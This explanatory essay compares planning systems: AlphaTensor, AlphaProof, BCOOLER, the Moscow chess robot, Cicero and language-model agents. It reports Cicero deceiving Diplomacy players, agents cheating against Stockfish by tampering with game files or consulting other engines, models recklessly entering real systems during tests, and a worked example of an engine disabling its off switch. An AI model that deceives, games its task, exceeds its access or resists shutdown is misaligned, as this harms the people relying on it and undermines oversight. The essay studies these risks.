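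AlphaTensor starts from a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that describes the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one ordinary multiplication, and the program wins when every entry in the table is zero. The patterns then add up exactly to the starting table, so the method is correct for all matrices of that size. Anyone can check this by repeating the addition, without trusting the neural network or knowing how the search found the answer.

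The program loses one point per move, and the game ends after a fixed number of moves. If the limit were 60 and this were the only rule, a program that finished on its last move would score −60, but so would a program that never finished. Fawzi and colleagues therefore subtract more points for an unfinished table, so that running out of moves always scores lower than finishing. The extra penalty is based on an upper bound on the number of patterns still needed. If that bound were five, the unfinished game would score −65.

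In another experiment, the AlphaTensor researchers added a reward for running quickly on a particular chip. The resulting methods ran faster than Strassen's on that chip but did less well on a different one. They were still correct there, because the guarantee covers correctness but not speed or the buildup of rounding errors. Communications of the ACM described AlphaTensor's results at the time as more theoretical than practical.

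AlphaDev writes programs in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor carries out, and its results went into everyday software. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, report that it found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46.

Testing can show whether such a small program is correct. Three different numbers can come in only six orders and five in 120, and a program that only compares numbers treats all lists with the same ordering alike. Trying every order therefore covers every list of different numbers. The researchers had no such complete test for VarInt, a routine that decodes whole numbers in a Google data format. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human one on single numbers. However, its reward for correctness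 depended on 80 inputs that the researchers chose to cover common uses, so an error on a rare input outside that set would not have lowered the reward.

Before the sorting programs went into use, Mankowitz and colleagues rewrote them in C++, a language that people can read more easily, and submitted them for review. The programs are now part of LLVM's standard C++ library, and the researchers estimate that computers run them trillions of times a day. A mistake could have spread widely, but the reviewers had short, fixed programs to inspect, and AlphaDev plays no part in running them. One of AlphaDev's shortcuts works only because an earlier instruction has already put two of the numbers in order, so a programmer who copied it elsewhere could introduce a bug.

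AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, taking two to three days for each.

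AlphaProof is only partly based on game-playing AIs. Its network learned to predict code and mathematical text before it learned to prove theorems, and Google's Gemini language models translated about a million problems into Lean for its training. For each Olympiad problem that required an answer, Gemini also proposed 500 candidates. AlphaProof quickly disproved at least 98% of the wrong answers to two problems, but only 7% of those to the hardest. Its actions are pieces of text, which are much less restricted than the legal moves of a game, although its software discards any step that Lean cannot carry out.

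The developers had to prevent AlphaProof from collecting its reward without a real proof. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets a person leave a gap in a proof and fill it in later. AlphaProof's software rejects any step that uses it. The software also contains axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) for splitting problems into parts and for switching from proving a statement to disproving it. Used elsewhere in a proof, these axioms could make false statements provable, so the developers restricted access to them. A separate final check confirms that each finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

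A proof checker cannot test whether a statement in Lean matches what people meant. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the automatic translation into Lean was right 60% of the time. Hubert and colleagues also found and corrected errors in public test sets that people had written, including contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. For the Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the proofs and gave them full marks.

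### Video compression and the choice of reward

A video encoder has to fit a clip into a limited number of bits. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to pick a number from 0 to 255 for each frame. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more bits. Planning helps because bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a busy ending. In one clip, the standard encoder ran short of bits before a late scene change, while MuZero had saved some for it.

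Some clips are harder to compress than others, so the researchers compared each attempt with the program's running average for the same clip and size target. The table uses invented numbers to show how the reward works.

| Past average | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Within the target, quality 38.0 | Within the target, quality 38.2 | +1 |
| Within the target, quality 38.0 | Over the target, quality 39.0 | −1 |
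| 20 units over the target | 10 units over the target | +1 |

In the last row, the program earns the full reward for a file that is still too large, so the target was not a hard limit. On 3,062 five-second clips from YouTube, MuZero exceeded the target in about 20% of cases, a variant with a slightly different reward in 16%, and the standard encoder in 64%. Only about 2% of MuZero's files were more than 5% over.

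The choice of quality measure mattered more. The reward used a measure based on pixel errors. At equal quality by that measure, the variant saved 6.28% of the bits on average, but at equal quality by VMAF, a measure intended to reflect what viewers perceive, it saved only 1.88%. The program had improved what its developers rewarded, which only partly matched what viewers would notice. Mandhane and colleagues suggest using VMAF in the reward instead.

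In these video compression tests, MuZero ran without its search to save time, and used the number its network rated highest for each frame. The results are therefore better evidence about a network trained with the help of planning than about a system that plans as it runs. The tests also used stored clips, which a video service can measure and compress again before anyone watches them.

### Cooling buildings

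*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of BCOOLER, a program that controlled settings for buildings' chillers (machines that cool water), pumps and cooling towers. DeepMind and Google ran the tests with Trane, which provides building-management systems. One site was a university, and the other had shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER's actions take effect in a building within minutes.

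Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and has about a minute to choose its settings. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 fixed rules, such as the allowed range for a chiller's water temperature. Ten neural networks then predict each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that must stay within limits. BCOOLER is a planning system because it compares predicted consequences before it acts, although it does not build a game tree.

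The ten networks often disagree, and BCOOLER treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It adds the spread of their predictions to both the temperature and the energy estimate. Suppose that the water may not be warmer than 45°F and that BCOOLER is comparing three combinations:

| Settings | Predicted temperature | With spread added | Predicted energy | With spread added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
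| A | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 500 ± 10 | 510 |
| B | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 45.2 | 480 ± 10 | 490 |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | 490 ± 30 | 520 |

BCOOLER rejects setting B because the water might be too warm. It then chooses A over C, although C has the lower predicted energy use, because the estimate for C is less certain. In 5% of its decisions it favors uncertain settings instead, to collect data for later training, but those settings must still pass the temperature test.

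This caution removes many of the "false treasures" that Bengio and colleagues warn about. It does not help when all ten networks make the same mistake, so the developers added other safeguards:

- The building's existing rule-based controller runs the equipment by default, and BCOOLER takes over only after an operator flips a switch.
- BCOOLER sends target values to the building's management system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the values before they reach the equipment.
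- The old controller takes over automatically if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than the tolerated amount or finds no permitted action.
- The developers and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off at any time. Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.
- Hand-written rules decide how many chillers run, because a chiller should not start or stop more than once every two hours and the networks look only 15 minutes ahead.

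BCOOLER is harder to stop safely than a chess engine because the building still needs cooling afterward, whereas a chess position stays as it is when Stockfish stops. Switching BCOOLER off is safe only because another controller is ready to take over.

Three-month tests at two sites alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old controller. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Both controllers sometimes went outside the limits, but BCOOLER stayed within them about as often as the old controller did.

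The developers still had to fix several faults. Early networks made predictions that depended little on the settings they were supposed to evaluate, because the old controller had varied its settings so little that a network could predict past energy use well from the conditions alone. Such a network is useless for planning because it predicts nearly the same result for every choice. The developers detected the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what cooling experts expected. They then restricted each network's inputs and trained on BCOOLER's own, more varied data.

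Other faults came from the limits themselves. Some contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, while others ruled out settings that the old controller had used without trouble. The building managers could easily recognize a bad situation but had never had to list every limit in advance. Russell's argument that people cannot completely state what they want applies even to a cooling plant, although here Trane and the developers could find and correct the mistakes.

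Sensors also caused problems, and one of these cases comes closest to a planner exploiting a flaw. The limit of 45°F applied to a sensor in the main water pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe's, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced water that measured only 43°F in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and BCOOLER did respect the limit as written. But a limit on a measurement protects people only if the sensor is accurate. If the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the same behavior would have made the water too warm while every reading BCOOLER was constrained by stayed within its limit.

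*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as two live experiments, not as a broad, lasting deployment. The survey also does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be predictive control, an older method that plans with a model of the equipment. Luo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centers. Which of the two methods these systems use matters little for controllability, since both choose actions by their predicted effects. BCOOLER's short operating record matters more, because a few months at two sites provide little evidence about rare failures.

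### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a robot arm playing chess at the Moscow Open broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. According to the Associated Press's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022), a video shows the arm taking one of the boy's pieces and then grabbing his finger as he tries to move. Four adults struggled to free him. PC Gamer's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger* explains that the boy had moved before the arm had finished. He returned the next day with his finger in a cast and completed the tournament.

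In a chess robot, a chess program picks a move, such as "bishop takes e5", and other software turns that move into a path for the arm and gripper. The chess program's environment model contains pieces and squares but no fingers, so making the program weaker or stronger would not have changed the danger. Only changes to the arm or its surroundings could have protected the boy, such as a sensor that detects hands, a weaker grip or a barrier.

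*Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (The Moscow Times, 2022) quotes Sergei Smagin, vice president of the Moscow Chess Federation, as saying that there are safety rules and that the child probably broke them under time pressure. But a rule is a poor safeguard if a hurried seven-year-old has to remember it, and the adults' struggle to free him suggests that nobody nearby had a quick way to open the gripper.

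Smagin also said this was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people. The accident shows how much the safety of chess programs can depend on what carries out their moves, not that the programs are hard to control. In Seoul, a person placed AlphaGo's stones and could see where Lee's hands were. The Moscow robot had no person between the program and the board, and its other safeguards did not make up for that.

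### Why the time to check matters

People can spend days checking a proof or a sorting program, and rejecting it wastes only computing time. BCOOLER makes 288 decisions a day, each within about a minute, so nobody can review them individually. Its operators have to set limits beforehand and intervene once something looks wrong. People had even less time to react to the arm in Moscow, which injured the boy before anyone could reach him.

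The checks also differ in how much they depend on the planner. Lean gives the same result for a proof whether it comes from AlphaProof or a student, and adding up AlphaTensor's patterns does not involve its network. BCOOLER's test for unsafe temperatures uses the same networks that recommend the settings, so if they underestimate the temperature, they can recommend a bad setting that also passes the test. The automatic cutoff uses actual measurements and can catch such an error, but only after the water has become too warm.

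Apart from the debatable case of the chiller sensor, none of the five DeepMind papers describes a program that gained reward by exploiting a flaw in its reward, simulator or checker. This is only modest evidence that the safeguards worked, because the developers wrote the papers mainly to report performance and describe no adversarial test like the one on KataGo. A planner can also find such flaws without an attacker. In AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, the developers closed the loopholes they could foresee and an exact check protected the results from many they did not foresee, but no exact check exists for whether a building will stay cool.

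## When more actions were allowed: Cicero and language-model agents told to win at chess

Stockfish can choose only moves, and BCOOLER only equipment settings. In two other cases the aim was still to win a game, but the program could do more. Meta's Cicero could write messages to its opponents in the board game Diplomacy. Later, researchers gave AI agents access to a computer and told them to win at chess, and some of the agents cheated. These cases test the effect of a wider action set only imperfectly, because the programs involve language models and also differ from Stockfish in what they learned and how they choose actions.

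### How Cicero turned plans into messages

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centers wins outright. Before each move, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. A player rarely gets far without another player's support, but promises are not binding.

Meta's team, which included Noam Brown of the Pluribus project, published Cicero in Science in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why self-play alone was not enough. A program that learns only from copies of itself may develop language and habits that make no sense to people. The team therefore combined a planner with a language model that had learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. Cicero prepares a message in five steps:

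1. The planner predicts what each player will do this turn, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses one move for Cicero, consisting of an order for each of its units.
3. From the moves that the recipient might plausibly make, it picks the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit both moves.
5. Filters reject candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

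For example, if Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, the language model may write a request for that help. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and it carries out its latest plan when the negotiation ends.

Cicero also adjusts its plan to the replies it receives. In one position, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. After a friendly reply, it predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and it pulled back its own fleet. After a hostile reply, it put the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacked.

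When the planner chooses Cicero's own move, it gives each option a score:

evaluation + 0.003 × ln(p)

Here p is the probability that a person would make the move after the same conversation, according to a model trained on human games, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second part of the formula is a penalty for moves that people would rarely make, such as attacking someone they have just promised to leave alone. Suppose that evaluations run from 0 to 1 and Cicero has made such a promise:

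| Move | Evaluation | Probability (p) | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.200 | 95% | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Attack | 0.215 | 5% | 0.009 | 0.206 |

Cicero attacks because the penalty is smaller than the expected gain. The evaluation comes from a network that does not take the messages as input, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero does not account for how a conversation will affect its relationships later in the game. A person might keep the promise to remain trusted, but Cicero's calculation does not directly include that benefit.

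### How the designers sought honesty

Cicero's main safeguard was that its planner chose a single move and its language model wrote messages to fit that move. Bakhtin and colleagues say this maximizes honesty but risks giving away planned attacks.

The training data caused a further problem, because people lie in Diplomacy and their moves then contradict their messages. In the supplement to the paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe a "lie score" for each turn, which estimates how likely a player is to be accused of lying at the start of the next turn, with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores when it trained the model that labels old messages with the moves they imply. The language model that writes Cicero's messages still learned from ordinary games, including the lies in them.

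Experts judged that 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 test situations fitted its plan. A filter for messages that contradict the plan caught 65% of them in a separate test. Another filter estimates how a message would change the other players' moves and blocks the message if Cicero's planned move would become less valuable. If Cicero is about to attack a neighbor, this filter tends to block messages that reveal the attack. Cicero was therefore designed to send true messages without telling people everything they would want to know.

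Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. These results are strong by human standards but not clearly superhuman.

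The team waited until after the games to tell the players that one of their opponents was a program, because it expected them to treat a program differently. One player had mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody identified Cicero.

### Broken promises

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. A program does not need to have beliefs or intentions to meet this definition, and Pluribus's bluffs count too. The preprint of their paper, *AI Deception* (2023), describes cases in the game transcripts that Meta's team had not reported:

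- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to help if anyone invaded, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- Playing Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. When that person asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where Cicero had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

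Meta describes Cicero more favorably. Bakhtin and colleagues call it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta's project page presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. According to *It never "intentionally" lies*, team member Mike Lewis wrote on Twitter that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally, but "sometimes it changes its mind".

A change of plan could explain the attack on Russia. Cicero can make a promise that fits its current plan, then find a slightly better move and play it without telling anyone. This may not be intentional betrayal, but it harms the player who relied on the promise just as much.

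The North Sea case does not fit this explanation because, as *AI Deception* points out, Cicero had arranged the attack before it made the promise. One possible cause is that the planner chose moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitates people filled in the moves for later turns. People in Diplomacy often promise help they do not intend to give, so the language model could have written a promise about the future that had no basis in the plan. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend probably also came from imitating human chat, since it had nothing to do with any planned move.

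If this is right, Cicero's deception had at least two sources, which need different fixes. Making the planner give more weight to keeping promises would not prevent the language model's false claim about a girlfriend, and even with better filters on the language model, the planner could still switch to a plan that breaks an earlier promise.

The transcripts show that Cicero deceived people but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Cicero won 20 of the 24. The researchers asked people to record their planned moves before negotiating and to mark messages they thought were lies. They also used software to compare promises with the moves that followed.

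| Measured on messages to people | Sent by Cicero | Sent by people |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a commitment, according to the software | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Recipient thought it was a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They knew a program was playing and could usually work out which players it controlled, so some of the suspicion may have been distrust of machines. They also marked as lies 273 of their own messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to each other (about 2%).

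The first row of the table is only a rough measure. About half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked for specific moves, so it could not detect a false promise of an alliance. Cicero's low rate is therefore compatible with the cases Park and colleagues found. The rate suggests that Cicero was less deceptive than a typical human player, but Meta had aimed for more than that.

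Cicero's messages may have contributed little to its success. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centers on average, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through planning, although the games had no human players, who might have responded more to conversation.

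Some developers have widened the action set more cautiously. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate through a fixed protocol with binding contracts instead of writing free text. Once two agents have signed a contract, neither can break it, so the contract holds regardless of what they learned in training.

### Agents that cheated against Stockfish

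A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, for example to read files or run other programs. For its 2025 study, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, the AI safety group Palisade Research told such agents to beat the chess engine Stockfish, to test how they would behave in a game they could not win. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task in a way that defeats its purpose.

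TIME reports that Palisade tested seven models in January and February 2025, with hundreds of trials for each. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. The cheating agents interfered with the game's software or, as *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) notes, got help from Stockfish, the engine they were supposed to beat. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) also lists o3, a later OpenAI model, among those that cheated in Palisade's study, although o3 was not among the seven in TIME's report.

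The researchers could read the notes the models wrote between moves. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It had distinguished the wording of the task from its likely purpose, and it acted on the wording.

The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that companies change their models without notice, so repeating the test could produce different results. The researchers excluded early trials in which o1-preview cheated more often, because its cheating rate later dropped, perhaps after OpenAI tightened its safeguards. R1's percentage is probably too low, because heavy demand for the model reduced its reasoning time.

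According to Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first, but both cheated in more than two-thirds of trials after the researchers added hints describing Stockfish as exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion".

### Games that the agents could win honestly

Palisade's test leaves open whether the agents cheated only because they had no hope of winning honestly. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, avoids this problem by putting agents in 30 chess positions and 20 Go positions that favored them. The opponent was Stockfish or KataGo, but the researchers presented it as another model's agent. Each agent had an hour and could restart the game up to six times.

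The prompt described a tournament to evaluate the agent's playing ability. It did not forbid help from a chess or Go engine, but the purpose of the tournament implied that the agent should play for itself. The researchers left a clue in the files that pointed to a source of such help. Noticing the clue did not count as cheating, but trying to get help or tamper with the game did, even if the attempt failed.

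| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |

Several agents therefore cheated often even when they could have won honestly. The last column shows that an agent's behavior in games does not reliably predict its behavior in other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but cheated every time in five other kinds of task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of the board games and in all the business assignments. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

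Outside games, Claude models entered real organizations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The test setup had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, while their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign of goals beyond those tasks.

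### Why the agents cheated and Stockfish did not

Stockfish was the stronger chess player in Palisade's games, but it couldn't cheat because it has no command for changing the opponent's files or using another engine. Its strength also did not protect it from an opponent that interfered with the game by means other than chess moves.

A wider action set is therefore necessary for this kind of cheating, but it does not explain why some agents cheated and others did not. Phan and colleagues ran six models with the same general-purpose agent software, and their cheating rates in the board games ranged from 14% for Kimi K3 to 100% for Grok 4.6. The choice of software also affected the rates. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50% of the board games with its own company's software and in 94% with the general-purpose software, while Kimi K3 cheated less with the general-purpose software.

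Another explanation is broad knowledge. An agent has to recognize that a file or a program could affect the game, and language models learn a great deal about computers from text. Stockfish models only the chessboard, so if a programmer gave it a command for editing files, its search could not predict that using the command could help it win. On four of CheatBench's other tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did. But they also cheated less often after finding a clue, so their weaker ability to find opportunities explains only part of the gap.

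Training on difficult tasks, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts, may account for some of the rest. Ladish told TIME that rewarding models for solving difficult challenges trains them "to be relentless". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such training substantially increases specification gaming, and that models do more of it when they reason for longer. The study did not establish whether the models learned to exploit flaws during training or whether their general style of reasoning was responsible. This training does not always lead to cheating, since OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models and did not cheat in Palisade's study.

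The most direct evidence is about the wording of the prompt. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, in which the prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. They then changed only one sentence, so that it asked about the agent's "chess ability with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with 20 games in each condition. An impossible task may leave an agent unsure what the user wants, which is also a reason to be cautious about Palisade's figures.

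Clearer instructions do not stop every model from cheating. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt of CheatBench's own chess task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never cheated, but Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%. A language model may or may not follow an instruction, whereas the limit on Stockfish's actions holds whatever the user types.

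None of these studies gave the same tools to a planning system without a language model, so they cannot show how much the wider action set matters by itself. A planning system without a language model would at least need an environment model that covers the tools. BCOOLER is slight evidence that such a system would not need knowledge from text. It had learned only from data about cooling equipment, yet it found a way to save energy by exploiting a mismatch between two temperature sensors.

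## What the cases share, and why no game player has resisted being switched off

The systems covered so far range from a chess engine on a laptop to a controller for a university's chillers. The first table compares how they choose their actions.

| System | Action set | Environment model | Program or off switch in the model? | Source of the objective | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Legal chess moves | Given | No | Rules of chess | One game |
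| AlphaGo, AlphaZero | Legal moves, resigning | Given | No | Rules of the game | One game |
| MuZero | Legal moves, or one number per video frame | Learned | No | Rules of the game, or developers' reward | One game or clip |
| Pluribus | Fold, call, raise | Given | No | Rules of poker | One hand |
| KataGo | Place a stone, pass | Given | No | Rules of Go | One game |
| AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaProof | One step of a method, program or proof | Given | No | Developers' reward | One problem |
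| BCOOLER | 12 equipment settings | Learned | No | Energy use, within managers' limits | 15 minutes ahead |
| Moscow chess robot | Chess moves, carried out by an arm | Given, for chess only | No | Rules of chess | One game |
| Cicero | Orders and messages | Rules given, players' behavior learned | No | Rules of Diplomacy, with a penalty for unusual moves | One game |
| Language-model agents at chess | Moves and computer commands | No separate model | Possibly, through knowledge from text | The prompt | One task |

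The second table shows how people checked each system's outputs, and its worst recorded failure.

| System | Check on outputs | Worst recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Test games for each new version | Lost a championship game when its time limit failed |
| AlphaGo, AlphaZero | A person placed the stones in the main matches | Lost to Lee after misjudging a position |
| MuZero | List of legal moves; people can measure a video file before using it | Exceeded the size target for about 20% of clips |
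| Pluribus | None beyond the rules | An early version bluffed too often |
| KataGo | None beyond the rules | Lost over 95% of test games to an adversarial policy |
| AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaProof | Exact checks, tests and human review | Methods tuned for one chip did less well on another |
| BCOOLER | The building's safety checks and a backup controller | Sometimes went outside its limits |
| Moscow chess robot | None that worked in time | Broke a child's finger |
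| Cicero | Filters on messages | Deceived other players |
| Language-model agents at chess | Researchers could read their notes | Tampered with the game or used another engine |

Some of these failures were serious, but in none of them did a program try to stop people from switching it off.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In a well-known argument, Omohundro (2008, *The basic AI drives*) predicted that, unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He used this example to argue that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm.

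Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a robot whose objective is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects a particular person to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that person, and nothing in its objective counts against murder. Copies of itself would protect it against the loss of one machine. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. It would resist being made to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

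All of these are instrumental goals. Omohundro calls them drives, meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk from the previous year, applies the prediction to almost every "sufficiently powerful" AI system, however people build it. He was describing a system that acts in the world and can predict how its actions will affect its own future, and no chess engine fits that description. So the prediction hasn't failed just because nobody has reported a chess program doing any of these things, even though chess programs were already superhuman in 2008 and have become far stronger since.

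Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays none when it is off. The logic is sound, but a program can act on it only if its calculations include both the effect of being off and some way of staying on. Stockfish's calculations include neither. Its objective is also narrower than the robot's, because its search scores only the current game, not wins in future ones.

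A different objection is that Omohundro assumed one particular kind of AI. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such predictions apply to systems that reason with explicit statements and maximize a single number. He contrasts these with systems in which many small parts adjust to one another and goals depend on context, as he thinks they do in people. This distinction may matter for future AI, but it does not explain why chess engines are harmless, because Stockfish maximizes a single number and has no context-dependent goals that might restrain it.

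### The same calculation with a switch added

If a chess engine's search gives one move a 95% chance of winning and another a 90% chance, the engine plays the first. A technician reaching for the plug doesn't change the position on the board, so the search produces the same two numbers and the engine plays the same move. This would be true even if the technician were certain to pull the plug a second later.

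Now suppose the engine's developers add the switch to its environment model, with a 10% chance that someone turns the program off during the game. A shutdown counts as a loss. They also add an action, "disable the switch", which lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point because it uses clock time.

If the engine leaves the switch alone, its chance of winning is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. If it disables the switch, its chance is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

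| Switch in the model? | "Disable" in the action set? | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.95 | Not available | Plays on |
| No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.94 | Leaves it alone |
| Yes | No | 0.855 | Not available | Plays on |
| Yes | Yes | 0.855 | 0.94 | Disables it |

The engine disables the switch only when the developers make both changes. It does not need to be better at chess or to have anything like a fear of death. With these numbers, disabling the switch is the better choice whenever the chance of shutdown is above about 1.1%.

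Adding the switch to the model could lead the engine to choose chess moves partly to avoid being interrupted, even if it had no way to disable the switch. If another move gave a 93% chance of winning before the technician could arrive, the engine would choose it over the 95% move with a 10% risk of shutdown.

The result also depends on how the developers score a shutdown. If they score it at 0.95, which is what the program expects from playing on, the program no longer gains by disabling the switch. But if they score a shutdown as a win, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.955. That is more than the program would expect with no chance of a shutdown, so it would have a reason to encourage one.

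*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes the problem more generally. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Acting is worth U, and being off is worth 0. If the person allows the plan with a fixed probability p, whether or not the plan is good, waiting is worth p × U. For a robot that expects its plan to be worthwhile, this is less than U unless p is 1. With p at 0.90 and U at 0.95, waiting is worth 0.855, as in the chess example.

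The proposed solution is to make the robot uncertain about what the person wants. Suppose the robot believes its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. If the person can tell which case is true and stops only the bad plan, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.8 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

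This works only if the person's judgment is good enough. In this example, if the person makes the wrong decision more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Chess engines have no such uncertainty about their objective. They don't resist being switched off because their calculations don't include the switch, and this would be true however poor the judgment of the person operating it. Years of harmless play by chess engines are therefore no evidence that a planner will defer to human judgment once it can predict a shutdown.

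### When an incentive can arise

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) presents a theorem that fits the table above. The theorem covers problems with a single decision, drawn as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its objective.

In ordinary chess, the path runs from the move through the position to the result. A path through the switch needs two arrows. Adding "disable" to the action set creates one from the decision to the switch, and adding the switch to the model creates one from the switch to the result. The theorem shows only that an incentive to disable the switch is possible. Whether disabling it increases the expected reward depends on the probabilities and rewards in the model.

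A program can also learn to protect itself without explicitly representing the switch, if its training rewards actions that prevent interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, includes one that tests for this. The program moves across a grid toward a goal, and one square on the direct route has a 50% chance of stopping it there. Pressing a button elsewhere on the grid removes this risk but requires a detour.

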